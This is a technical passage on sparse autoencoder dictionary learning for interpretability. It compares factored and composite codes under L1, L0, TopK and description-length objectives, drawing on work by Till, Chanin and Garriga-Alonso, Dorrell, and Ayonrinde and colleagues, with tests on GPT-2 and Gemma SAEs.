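To compare the losses, let features 1 and 2 have strength 1, let feature 3 have strength m, and let all three directions be orthogonal. Write p₁₂ for the share of tokens with both 1 and 2, p₃ for the share with feature 3, and λ for the penalty per active latent. The composite dictionary saves λ on each token with both 1 and 2. It also saves λ on each token with feature 3, because no latent fires for that feature, but there it leaves a squared error of m². Its loss is therefore lower when

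λ(p₁₂ + p₃) > p₃m²

With λ = 0.1, m = 1 and p₁₂ = 0.05, the two sides are equal at p₃ = 0.005/0.9, or about 0.56%. If feature 3 occurs on a smaller share of tokens than this, the dictionary that ignores it has the lower loss. The pair therefore has to be more than m²/λ − 1 = 9 times as common as the feature it displaces. Under an L1 penalty, the saving is only 0.59λ per joint token, so the threshold drops to about 0.33%.

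One reader of the post thought splitting features too finely was the better way to err, since researchers can still trace a computation through a feature that is split into several pieces. Till agreed with most of this, but pointed out that feature 3 is missing from the dictionary altogether, even as part of a combination.

### Lowering the penalty or adding latents

The obvious remedy is a smaller λ. With the pair on 5% of tokens, feature 3 loses its latent if it is rarer than this:

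| Penalty λ | Feature 3 at strength 1 | Feature 3 at strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.56% | 3.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.26% | 1.25% |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 0.21% |

The threshold falls roughly in proportion to λ but never reaches zero. At λ = 0.01 the pair has to be 99 times as common as a feature of strength 1, and the frequencies of words and topics differ by much more than that.

Till's own objection is that a smaller λ also weakens the pressure towards sparse descriptions. If two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, their losses differ by λ times the difference in L0, so at a very small λ the factored dictionary has almost the same loss as one with arbitrary directions and many active latents. He doubts that a good intermediate value exists, because Bricken and colleagues tried a range of penalties and found feature splitting everywhere. That is weak evidence, since splitting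 would also appear if the network itself had the finer features.

The other remedy is a wider dictionary. Four latents are enough to represent both the composite code and feature 3, unless the proportions of features 1 and 2 vary and the fourth latent represents a second mixture of them instead of feature 3.

Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as an allocation problem of this kind. They give feature i nᵢ latents, leaving a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) on that feature, and minimise the sum of pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ) while the nᵢ add up to the width. They assume that each latent serves a single feature, though they acknowledge that absorption violates this. Till's case still fits if the plane of features 1 and 2 counts as one two-dimensional feature. A third latent in that plane lowers the loss by λp₁₂, and a first latent for feature 3 lowers it by p₃(m² − λ). Comparing these two reductions gives the condition above.

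The large number of pairs leaves less room in the dictionary for rare features, though the effect is smaller than a simple count suggests. A hundred independent features, each on 10% of tokens, form 4,950 pairs, and each pair occurs on 1% of tokens. At λ = 0.1, the first pair latent lowers the loss by 0.001, as much as a latent for a feature of strength 1 that occurs on 0.11% of tokens. But if a token has ten active features, at most five pair latents can replace them. All 4,950 pair latents together therefore save fewer than 5 active latents per token on average, while the sum of their separate savings is 49.5.

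A commenter suggested training an SAE with a heavy penalty, freezing it, then training a second one on whatever the first failed to reconstruct. In the three-feature case, that residual contains only feature 3, so the second SAE should find it. Till thought the scheme would still need a penalty on overlapping directions, because the pair latent would stay in the first SAE.

### A fixed number of active latents

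TopK and BatchTopK training has no λ, so a conjunction latent helps only as much as the activation slot it frees can reduce reconstruction error elsewhere.

In a BatchTopK SAE the slots belong to the whole batch, so a slot freed on one token can go to another. Let θ be the activation at the cutoff, meaning that latents above θ stay on and latents below it become zero. With orthogonal directions of length one, a latent with activation θ removes θ² of squared error, so one more slot is worth about θ². Feature 3 also occupies a slot whenever it fires. The composite dictionary therefore has the lower error when

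θ²(p₁₂ + p₃) > p₃m²

This is the earlier condition with θ² in place of λ, so a cutoff of θ = 0.32 has about the same effect as a penalty of λ = 0.1 per active latent. In a TopK SAE, the freed slot can only be used on the same token, so its value varies by token and is zero when the token has k or fewer active features.

If there are enough slots for every feature that is present, θ² is effectively zero and the conjunction latent has no advantage. If there are too few slots and every feature has the same strength, θ² equals m², and any pair that ever occurs can displace feature 3, because the slot that feature 3 uses would remove just as much error elsewhere. Real features vary in strength, so most cases fall between these two, but the incentive to combine features still depends on how L0 compares with the number of features present.

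### Setting L0 too low

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested that comparison directly. They generated synthetic activations from orthogonal features, so they knew the true L0, the average number of features present. They trained BatchTopK SAEs on 15 million samples at different L0 settings.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest set-up had five features in 20 dimensions, each present 40% of the time, for a true L0 of 2. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. An SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five. When they started another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with L0 set to 1.8, it moved away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. With negative correlations, those latents gained a negative component instead.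 They expect the negative case to be common in language, and give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a bit of "minus Harry Potter".

The larger set-up had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent mixed several features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. The trained SAE nevertheless reconstructed better than the correct dictionary at the same L0, with a mean squared error of 2.73 against 4.88. It also did better across the low L0 settings plotted. Researchers often compare SAE designs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, and below the true L0 that comparison would rank the correct dictionary behind the SAE with mixed latents.

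They also prove that training leaves the correct solution whenever some tokens have more active features than slots. Suppose a token contains features i and j, but only the latent for i gets a slot. Tilting that latent by a small amount ε towards j lowers the error on this token in proportion to ε, while the added error on all other tokens grows only with ε². A small enough tilt therefore lowers the total error, even if i and j are uncorrelated. The proof covers SAEs without offsets and features with positive strengths, so it predicts only positive tilts. In a remark, they extend the argument to the negative components, but these probably need the constant offset. If the offset supplies an average amount of a feature, a latent that fires when that feature is usually absent can improve the reconstruction by subtracting it.

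### Mixing and conjunction latents

A tilted latent can look like a conjunction latent because both have decoder directions between a and b. But the tilted latent fires on A with or without B, so it adds some of b even when B is absent, while the conjunction latent fires only when both are present.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso illustrate mixing with two latents, only one of which can be active on each token. A occurs alone on 40% of tokens and with B on another 40%, and B never occurs alone. The factored dictionary has an average error of 0.4. If the latent for A tilts towards B while the other latent stays on B, the error falls to about 0.154. The error falls to zero if one latent points along a and the other along a + b. This is feature absorption, so the best dictionary in this example is a composite code.

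Mixing has the advantage when both features also occur alone and there is no third latent. If A alone, B alone and both together each occur on 10% of tokens, and one latent may fire per token, the errors are:

| Dictionary | Latents | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 0.100 |
| A, and a conjunction latent | 2 | 0.050 |
| B, and a latent for A tilted 32° towards B | 2 | 0.038 |
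| Composite code | 3 | 0 |

With two latents, the tilted dictionary is the best of these, but a composite code with a third latent is better still. Widening the dictionary can therefore remove the mixing by producing a conjunction latent. If two latents can be active per token, the factored dictionary's error falls to zero without mixing or a conjunction latent.

Having too few latents causes the same tilting as having too few slots. *Feature Hedging* (2025), an earlier paper by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, examines an SAE with a single latent and two features, one of which occurs only when the other does. The loss has one minimum, where the latent's direction lies between that of the general feature and that of the two features combined. The paper attributes this to the squared error, which favours partly reconstructing several features over perfectly reconstructing one. For anti-correlated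 features, a stronger L1 penalty did not help, because the negative component in the encoder does not raise L0.

With an exact reconstruction and a penalty λ, only the conjunction latent improves the objective, because it lowers the number of active latents. The tilted latent does not change that number, and the error it would lower is already zero. Under a fixed budget, both latents lower the error, so they cannot be distinguished by reconstruction quality.

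### Setting L0 too high

In the 50-feature set-up, an L0 of 18 also gave mixed latents, though many of the others were still correct. When there are spare slots for active latents, many dictionaries reconstruct well, and the training loss barely favours the correct one. For example, a dictionary with latents along a − 0.2b and b can reconstruct A alone exactly by adding 0.2b to cancel the −0.2b. This takes two active latents instead of one, which doesn't increase the loss if the second slot would otherwise be empty.

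Training recovers more easily from an L0 that is too high than from one that is too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started some SAEs at an L0 of 20 and others at 2, then gradually moved both to the correct value of 11. The SAEs that started at 20 ended with the correct features. Those that started at 2 kept many wrong ones, presumably because gradient descent pushes SAEs towards wrong latents when L0 is too low but not when it is too high.

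Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found something similar with an L1 penalty. He trained ReLU SAEs on 256 synthetic features in 64 dimensions, and in some settings paired features so that the specific one never occurred without the general one. In theory, the best dictionary for two such features has one latent for the general feature and one for the pair. None of his 200 main runs produced a merged latent, and none recovered the full set of features. A further 3,300 runs with a more usual optimiser gave the same result, including 1,100 with only 128 latents. In the main runs the SAEs reconstructed their inputs almost perfectly, but with about 12 to 28 times as many active latents as active features.

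These runs don't refute the displacement condition, which is about the lowest losses two dictionaries can reach, not which one training finds. The penalties were also light (at most 0.02 in the units used here, for features of strength 1 to 2), and the definition of a merge was strict. But a dictionary can evidently have no conjunction latents and still have hardly any latents that match a feature.

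### Estimating the right L0

For a language model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a proxy, the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Cosine similarity is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. If many latents include some of the same frequent feature, their decoder directions become more similar and the average rises. In the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0 for both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. The JumpReLU SAEs also settled near the correct L0 over a wide range of penalties.

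They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on two small language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b, using 500 million tokens for each SAE. For comparison, they measured sparse probing, in which a simple classifier detects a labelled concept from only a few latents, on more than 100 tasks. In both models the similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below roughly 200, and probing worked best at about the same L0. The similarity had a clear minimum on Llama, but on Gemma's layer 5 it stayed almost flat above 200 and reached its lowest value somewhere in that range, so the bend in the curve was a better guide than the minimum.

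JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma's layer 12 had their minimum at an L0 of 250 to 300, against about 200 for BatchTopK SAEs, and did much better than them at probing when L0 was high. BatchTopK SAEs use the same cutoff for all latents, unlike JumpReLU SAEs, and at an L0 of 750 some of their latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely. Most of the public SAEs surveyed had an L0 below 100, which is too low by this estimate.

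Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the proxy mainly for ruling out values of L0 that are clearly wrong, and they tested it on only a few layers. The proxy also can't distinguish mixing from conjunction latents, because both raise the average similarity. In the composite code for A and B, the conjunction latent has a similarity of 0.71 with each of the other two latents.

It is also doubtful that a language model has a single correct L0. In the comments on *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a forum post about the same research, a reader asked what the goal should be if a model has almost unlimited features whose importance falls off like a power law. In that case every dictionary leaves out a long tail of rare features, and the reader expected spare latents to be used for absorption when features are correlated. The problem doesn't arise in the synthetic set-ups, which have only 5 or 50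 features, all common enough to get a latent.

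## What optimal dictionaries look like

Comparing the total losses of two dictionaries shows which one is better, but not which one training will reach. Training changes the dictionary in small steps that lower the loss, and settles only where no small step lowers it further. Such a dictionary is a local optimum, and a quite different dictionary may have a lower loss. So the factored code could survive training if it is a local optimum, even though the composite code has a lower loss.

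Dorrell works out what a local optimum must look like under an L1 penalty. He leaves out the encoder and lets each activation take any non-negative value, while the decoder directions have length one and the constant offset is learned. He writes the penalty as 2λ times L1, so a λ of 0.1 in the earlier examples is 0.05 in his formulas. With this scaling, the reconstruction at a local optimum falls exactly λ short of the input along each active latent's decoder direction.

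### A condition on every latent

Dorrell's main condition links the angles between decoder directions to the way the latents fire together. Let u_j be the activation of latent j divided by its average over all tokens, so that u_j is 0 when the latent is off and averages 1. Now pick a latent i and keep only the tokens on which it is off. Each of these tokens gives a point whose coordinates are the u-values of the other latents. The convex hull of these points is the set of all their weighted averages. At a local optimum,

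(1 − cos θ_i1, 1 − cos θ_i2, …) ∈ convex hull of {(u₁, u₂, …) on tokens where f_i = 0}

where θ_ij is the angle between the decoder directions of latents i and j.

With only two latents, the hull is the interval from the smallest to the largest u_j that occurs while latent i is off. The target 1 − cos θ is 0 if the two directions are the same, 1 if they are orthogonal and 2 if they are opposite.

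In the factored code for A and B, with each feature on 10% of tokens, B's latent has a u-value of 10 when B is present, because its average activation is a tenth of its active value. If the features are independent, B is sometimes present and sometimes absent while A is off, so the interval runs from 0 to 10. Every possible angle falls inside this interval, so the factored code passes. It also passes at a correlation of 0.5, because B still occurs without A on 4.5% of tokens. The result depends on the range of B's activation while A is off, so correlation has little effect until B stops occurring alone.

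A small change to the dictionary shows why. Suppose the activation of A's latent falls by ε wherever B is active, and B's decoder direction tilts towards a to compensate. On a token with both features, the reconstruction stays the same and L1 falls by about ε. But on a token with B alone, A's latent would need an activation of −ε, which is impossible. Adding ε to that latent on every token, and subtracting it again through the constant offset, avoids the negative value but leaves the average L1 0.9ε higher than before, which makes the loss worse. A little tilting does survive when features are correlated and λ is above zero, but it vanishes as λ approaches zero.

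### Labradors and dogs

Suppose one latent fires for dogs and another for labradors. Every text that mentions a labrador also mentions a dog, so the labrador latent is off whenever the dog latent is off. The interval then shrinks to the single point 0, and the pair can meet the condition for a local optimum only if 1 − cos θ is 0, meaning that the two latents have the same direction.

The small change that failed for A and B works here. The dog latent's activation can fall by ε on labrador tokens while the labrador direction tilts towards "dog", and no token needs a negative activation. Repeating this step keeps lowering L1 until the dog latent no longer fires on labrador tokens, which is called feature absorption. Dorrell concludes that no optimal latent fires only when another latent is active.

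The same rule excludes a dictionary in which the latents for A, B and their conjunction all fire on a joint token, because the conjunction latent would then fire only when A's latent does. Till's requirement that the A and B latents switch off on joint tokens therefore follows from local optimality under L1.

Splitting and absorption both restore stability by making the latents mutually exclusive. Dorrell treats absorption as splitting with a leftover category, here every dog that isn't a labrador. For on/off categories of which at most one is active, with q_j the share of tokens in category j and some tokens in none, his condition becomes

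sum over j ≠ i of q_j(1 − cos θ_ij) ≤ 1

for every latent i. Orthogonal directions always satisfy this. The composite code for A and B also consists of three mutually exclusive latents. With independent features, the largest of its three sums is about 0.09, so it passes easily.

The factored and composite codes for A and B can therefore both be local optima. The factored code for colours and shapes also passes the test, although some colour is always present. Setting the offset to the average of the nine vectors puts the colour directions 120° apart. The red latent's targets are then 1.5 for green, 1.5 for blue and 1 for each shape, which is exactly the average of the six points with red off.

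Similarly, a feature with no latent can stay in the residual (the part of the activation vector that the dictionary fails to reconstruct) if it varies widely enough while each latent is off. In Till's three-feature case, feature 3 can occur while the latents for features 1 and 2 are off, so a dictionary that omits it can be a local optimum. But labradors occur only with dogs, so if a dictionary has a dog latent and no labrador latent, the dog direction has to tilt towards the labrador direction, even if the two features are orthogonal.

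### One latent for each ray

These conditions compare a dictionary with small changes to the latents it already uses. The outcome changes when the dictionary has spare latents, because L1 favours a single latent that points in the same direction as the activation vector.

In *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008) removed the limit on dictionary size to get a version of dictionary learning whose only local optimum is the global one. With an L1 penalty on the activations, an optimal dictionary is then a copy of the data, in which each data point has its own entry and is reconstructed by one activation. They regarded this solution as trivial and proposed mixing the L1 penalty with one on the activations' squares, which gives smaller dictionaries. They also warned that a search over the dictionary and the activations can still get stuck in local minima, however large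 the dictionary.

The guarantee needs a very large dictionary. Dorrell shows that a width of N(N + 1)/2 is sufficient for N data points, which would be about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents for the 8 billion activation vectors of Bricken and colleagues.

The solution often needs far fewer latents. Data points on the same ray, a straight line outwards from the constant offset, can share a latent because they differ only in activation. Points within λ of the offset need no latent, because activating one would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the error. Dorrell shows that the narrowest dictionary with the lowest possible loss has one latent for each ray containing a data point more than λ from the offset.

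The number of rays depends on the offset. As λ approaches zero, the best offset is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data. If more than half of the data lies at one point, that point is the geometric median. For independent A and B, 81% of tokens contain neither feature, so the best offset is zero. The remaining tokens lie on three rays, along a, b and a + b, and the ideal dictionary is the composite code. For colours and shapes, the geometric median is the centre of the nine vectors, which gives nine rays and nine latents.

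Ten independent on/off features can form 1,023 combinations, each with its own ray. If the strengths vary independently, almost every token with two or more features has its own ray, and the number of latents grows with the amount of data. So under L1, feature splitting continues after the dictionary has one latent per feature.

### When one more latent helps

Dorrell also gives a test for whether a dictionary has reached this point. Suppose a token has a residual of length r. A new latent that points along the residual and fires on that token alone with a small activation t changes the token's loss by

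t² − 2t(r − λ)

This is negative for small t whenever r is greater than λ. Adding a latent therefore can't improve a locally optimal dictionary in which no token has a residual longer than λ, and Dorrell proves that such a dictionary is also globally optimal.

In the factored code with the offset at zero, each active latent leaves a residual of λ along its own direction. A token with A alone has a residual of length λ, the longest that passes the test. A token with both features has residuals of λ along a and along b, which combine to a length of √2·λ, about 1.41λ, so the factored code fails on every joint token. This holds for any λ small enough to leave its latents active. The frequency of joint tokens matters only when latents are scarce; otherwise, a single joint token in a billion is enough for the code to fail.

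A new latent along a + b would start with an activation of about 0.41λ and lower the joint token's loss by 0.17λ². Once this latent exists, the best code for the joint token uses it alone. It leaves a residual of λ along a + b, whose component along a or b is only 0.71λ, too small to activate the latents for A and B.

The claim that a lone A leaves exactly λ depends on the offset being zero, and Dorrell's appendix shows that the optimal offset makes the average residual zero. The factored latents under-reconstruct their features on 10% of tokens, so the offset makes up for part of this by adding λ/9 of each feature to every token. The residuals change slightly:

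| Token | Residual with the offset at zero | Residual with the best offset |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 0 | 0.16λ |
| A only | λ | 1.006λ |
| A and B | 1.41λ | 1.41λ |

Strictly, then, even a lone A fails the test. A latent of its own would lower its loss by only about 0.00004λ². A conjunction latent lowers the loss on a joint token by more than 4,000 times as much, so the offset hardly changes the comparison.

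Training may still miss the improvement. The benefit of using an unused latent depends jointly on its decoder direction and its activation, so a small change to only one of them has no first-order effect. A common remedy is resampling, which redirects unused latents toward whatever the dictionary reconstructs badly. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and resampling after 5,000 steps led to a lower final loss.

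### Testing the conditions on GPT-2

Dorrell checked the condition on an existing ReLU SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small with an L1 penalty. On 65,024 tokens of the web text used to train the SAE, about 3,700 latents were active on more than 0.5% of tokens. None of the 14 million ordered pairs of these latents violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs and still no violations. A search over sets of up to 100 latents also found none, but it tested only 25 latents as the one that is off.

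To show that the test can fail, he ran the same SAE on activations from other layers:

| Layer | Share of variance left unexplained | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77% | 146 |
| 6 | 47% | 22 |
| 7 | 30% | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14% | 0 |
| 9 | 25% | 0 |
| 10 | 138% | 3 |

On layer 8, English Wikipedia produced no violating pairs, but French and German Wikipedia and computer code did. The violations were hierarchies that were absent from the training data. For example, one latent responds to foreign expressions in English text, such as "résumé". On French text it fires so widely that latents for ordinary grammar fire only when it is active.

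Finding no violations among 14 million pairs in the training data is weaker evidence than it seems. As Dorrell notes, a single token on which the narrower latent fires without the broader one can be enough for a pair to pass. For example, a latent that is active on 0.5% of tokens has a u-value of 200 at its typical strength, and an orthogonal pair needs only 1. So a latent that fires alongside a broader one 99.9% of the time would pass. The factored and composite codes can both satisfy the condition, so passing it doesn't show which of them the SAE learned.

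We can also use Dorrell's figures to run a rough version of the new-latent test. In his convention, the training penalty corresponds to a median λ of 2.32, and on that scale a typical activation vector is about 75 units from the mean. With 14% of the variance unexplained, a typical residual is about 28 units long, or 12 times λ. An ideal coder would therefore gain from an extra latent on almost any token, and the SAE is far from the width at which splitting would stop.

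Dorrell notes that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can pass them and still not be a local optimum. He also notes that he tested only pairs and some larger sets, and that he studied the objective without an encoder. An SAE's encoder restricts which codes it can produce, as O'Neill and colleagues proved. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that the usual near-linear encoder probably can't reach the solutions covered by identifiability theory, which studies when data determine a unique dictionary. The L1 objective therefore leads to one latent per ray, but a trained SAE may fall well short of that.

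### Theorems that recover the features

Other theoretical work reaches more favourable conclusions, usually by assuming that the features are sparse and independent. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, derived a condition much like Dorrell's and proved that a strict version is sufficient when the dictionary has as many entries as dimensions. They also showed that the correct dictionary is very likely a local optimum given random sparse activations and enough samples. Geng and Wright (2011), in *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning*, extended this kind of result to dictionaries with more entries than dimensions. Both results assume a dictionary of the correct size, so they are consistent with Dorrell's finding that the factored code is stable when it has no spare latents.

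*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an SAE whose encoder and decoder share weights, with no offset and no L1 penalty. Each feature is absent independently with probability S. As S approaches 1, the true features become an optimal solution if no two feature directions point partly the same way. If the SAE also has exactly as many latents as there are features, that solution is unique.

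Outside this limit, recovery can fail badly. In one example, two features with opposite directions have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, so they mostly cancel in the activation vector and the SAE returns 0.2 and 0. In experiments with 200 features in 20 dimensions, each latent responded to fewer features as the features became sparser, which fits the theory.

The factored and composite codes differ only on tokens that contain both A and B, and these tokens disappear in the extreme-sparsity limit. If each feature independently appears on a share p of tokens, then only a share p of the tokens with A also contain B, and that share goes to zero as p does. The theorem therefore has no bearing on the choice between the two codes at realistic sparsity.

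Tang and colleagues do the same with an approximate loss that counts only tokens containing a single feature. They bound the approximation error by n²(1 − S)²C, where n is the number of features and C is the largest squared error on any token. They require 1 − S to be at most 1/n, which means at most about one feature per token on average. When 1 − S equals 1/n, the bound equals C and provides no information, so the approximation can be trusted only for much sparser data.

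They prove that a dictionary of the true features has almost no approximate loss if the feature directions barely overlap. The current version of the paper also shows that a dictionary with spare latents has zero approximate loss whenever it correctly reconstructs each feature on its own. Some dictionaries do this without a latent for any true feature. The composite and factored codes for A and B both reconstruct each feature correctly on its own. Dorrell summarises the work as showing that only true recovery minimises this loss, but that does not hold for dictionaries with spare latents.

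Tang and colleagues' synthetic benchmark has 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is present on about 1% of tokens, so a token has roughly ten features, well outside the range of their theorem. They trained SAEs with 16,000 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it. TopK and BatchTopK SAEs each recovered about 85% of the features. The ReLU SAE recovered none, and its average best match was 0.21, little better than the roughly 0.15 expected from random directions, so its training probably failed for reasons beyond the choice of penalty. The TopK result shows that an SAE can keep latents for separate features even when it has many more latents than there are features. But the score uses only the best match for each feature, so at least 15,000 latents don't affect it, and any number of them could be conjunctions.

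## Counting bits instead of active latents

Description length includes the bits needed to identify which latents are active. Identifying an active latent takes more bits when the dictionary is wider or when that latent rarely fires, whereas its L0 or L1 penalty doesn't depend on either factor.

### Sending activations to a receiver

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activation vectors to a friend who accepts a small error. The sender runs the SAE's encoder and transmits the latent activations for every token. The sender also transmits the decoder, once, so that the friend can turn the activations back into vectors. This is a two-part code, and its length is

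description length = bits for the latent activations + bits for the decoder

The number of bits needed for the activations grows with the number of tokens, while the number needed for the decoder stays fixed. For a large dataset, Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore ignore the decoder and count only the activation bits per token.

The tolerance ε can limit either the reconstruction error or the rise in the network's prediction loss when x̂ replaces x. Among the SAEs within the tolerance, the one with the shortest description best explains the activations. This criterion applies the minimum description length (MDL) principle, an older rule for choosing between statistical models.

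Ayonrinde and colleagues use the rule only to choose between SAEs after training. They fix a tolerance, train SAEs with different widths and L0 values that meet it, and round the activations as coarsely as the tolerance allows. They then make a histogram of each latent's rounded values, including zero, and compute how many bits an efficient code would need for it. A latent that is only ever on or off needs at most one bit per token, while one with many different strengths can need more. They tried this on SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits.

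A May 2023 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread had similarly proposed defining features as "the simplest factorization of the activations", where simplicity means the total information in the sparse code and the dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) used description length to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose latents come in small blocks. At a fixed error, blocks of two to four latents gave the shortest descriptions of activations from the image model DINOv3. L0 would be a poor basis for that comparison, because an active block takes several numbers to describe and an active latent takes only one.

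### Reading latents one at a time

The shortest message need not be readable. A powerful nonlinear decoder might compress the activations further, but the meaning of each number could then depend on all the others. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require "independent additivity", which means that the explanation of a set of active latents is the sum of the explanations of the individual latents:

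e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

For words, the sum is roughly concatenation, so "big", "blue" and "ball" combine into "big blue ball". For activation vectors, it is ordinary addition, so the linear decoder of an SAE satisfies the condition. The reason given for the condition is that a person can keep only so much in mind. A dictionary of 25,000 latents has about 312 million pairs, too many for anyone to check how each pair interacts.

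From this condition, they infer that the description length is a sum over latents:

bits per token = H(latent 1) + H(latent 2) + … + H(latent D)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits that the best code needs for a variable with known frequencies. Such a code spends log₂(1/p) bits on an event with probability p. For a latent that fires on a share p of tokens and is otherwise off, the entropy is

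H(p) = p·log₂(1/p) + (1 − p)·log₂(1/(1 − p))

An independently additive decoder doesn't strictly require each latent to be coded separately. A linear decoder adds up the same directions however it receives the activations, so a sender could still exploit the fact that two latents usually fire together. Coding each latent separately is an additional choice that suits a reader who interprets latents one by one. Any preference for the factored or composite code based on description length follows from that choice.

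### A bound and three numbers for GPT-2

Without knowing how often each latent fires, the sender can name each active latent by its position in the dictionary and add its value. That gives Ayonrinde and colleagues an upper bound:

bits per token ≤ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

B is the number of bits per value, and log₂ D is the number needed to pick one of D latents. They compare three ways to send activations from GPT-2 Small, with B = 7:

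| Message | Calculation | Published | From the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L0 = 65 and D = 25,000 | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation vector | 768 × 7 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One latent for every possible 128-token sequence | 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 13,993 | 2,006 |

The last published figure, 13,993, doesn't follow from the formula. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so naming one sequence of 128 tokens takes 1,999 bits, and adding a 7-bit value brings the total to 2,006. The published figure is the product of 1,999 and 7 instead of their sum.

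A reader of the forum version of *Interpretability as Compression* noticed this. The reply confirmed that the calculation had multiplied by 7 for the bits in a value, and added that 1,999 would still exceed the SAE's 1,405. The one-latent code therefore moves from last place to second, behind the SAE and ahead of the raw vector.

The raw figure is slightly low, too. It uses B = 7, which is enough for SAE activations because they are never negative and need no sign bit. Raw activations can be negative, so they need 8 bits per value, which brings the raw vector to 6,144 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues also call the comparison slightly unfair, because the SAE loses some information (it explains 93% of the variance) and the alternatives don't.

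A larger problem is the dictionary in the one-latent code. It is described as having an entry for each activation vector in the dataset, but the calculation counts every possible sequence. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion vectors, and naming one entry in a dictionary of that size takes only 33 bits. With a 7-bit value, the message is 40 bits per token, far shorter than the SAE's. Counting bits per token therefore doesn't rule out memorising the data. Ruling that out depends on the decoder, which in this case would be a copy of the dataset.

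The bound is also loose. *BitSparse* (2026), on storing the activations of networks with ReLU units, gives the entropy of each entry as H(share of zeros) plus the bits needed for its value when it isn't zero. If all 25,000 latents fire equally often, this comes to about 1,107 bits for the same SAE. Identifying an active latent takes about 10 bits instead of 14.6, mainly because the bound includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the latents, which carries no information. Differences in how often latents fire lower the total further.

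A conjunction latent saves a different number of bits under the bound than under the entropy. Under the bound, every name takes log₂ D bits, so replacing two active latents with one saves 21.6 bits on a joint token of this SAE. An efficient code gives rarer latents longer names, so a conjunction latent, which fires less often than the latents it replaces, has a longer name than either of them.

### A and B in bits

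Ayonrinde and colleagues test the effect on two on/off features, comparing the same two codes as for A and B. Suppose each feature is present on a share p of tokens and both are present on a share q. The costs per token are

factored: 2H(p)

composite: 2H(p − q) + H(q)

with q = p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 0.1 and independent features, the factored code takes 0.938 bits per token and the composite code 0.954. The factored code is shorter, although it has more active latents on average (0.20 against 0.19).

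The bits for each kind of token show where the difference comes from:

| Features on the token | Share of tokens | Bits, factored | Bits, composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 81% | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| One of the two | 18% | 3.47 | 3.62 |
| Both | 1% | 6.64 | 6.92 |

In the factored code, A's and B's latents each fire on 10% of tokens, so reporting that one is on takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and a token with both features takes 6.64 bits. The composite code reports that token with a single conjunction latent, which fires on 1% of tokens. Reporting it takes log₂ 100, which is also 6.64 bits, so using a single latent saves no bits. The composite code also has to report that its other latents are off, which brings its total to 6.92 bits.

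The conjunction latent takes fewer bits to name when the features occur together more often. At ρ = 0.5 it takes 4.2 bits, and the composite code averages 0.837 bits per token, while the factored code stays at 0.938. The two codes have the same average length at about ρ = 0.16, where the features occur together about 2.5 times as often as chance would predict. Above that point, the composite code is shorter.

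The switching point depends strongly on how common the features are:

| Each feature is present on | Correlation at the switch | Joint tokens compared with chance | Share of A's tokens that also contain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of tokens | 0.40 | 1.9 times | 58% |
| 10% | 0.16 | 2.5 times | 25% |
| 1% | 0.017 | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.0017 | 2.7 times | 0.27% |

For rare features, the ratio in the third column approaches e, about 2.72, and the switching correlation falls roughly in proportion to p. Most features of a language model are probably rare, and features that share a topic often co-occur at far more than three times the chance rate. Two features that are each present on 1% of tokens need to share only 2.7% of their tokens for the composite code to be shorter. So minimising description length keeps unrelated features separate, but often combines even loosely related ones.

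This comparison assumes that the dictionary has a spare latent. In the forum version, Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider a dictionary of fixed width with one latent left to assign. That latent could represent a new, rarely used direction, which reduces the error, or the conjunction of two features already in the dictionary, which may shorten the message. They expect this choice to make the condition for adding the conjunction stricter than the two-feature model suggests. It is the same choice as in Till's case of the rare third feature, with bits in place of the L0 penalty.

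### The information is the same in both codes

The two codes differ in length even though they carry the same information. Both describe the same four possibilities (neither feature, A alone, B alone, both), and the active latents in one code determine which are active in the other. A sender who coded all the latents together would therefore need the same number of bits with either dictionary, the joint entropy of A and B.

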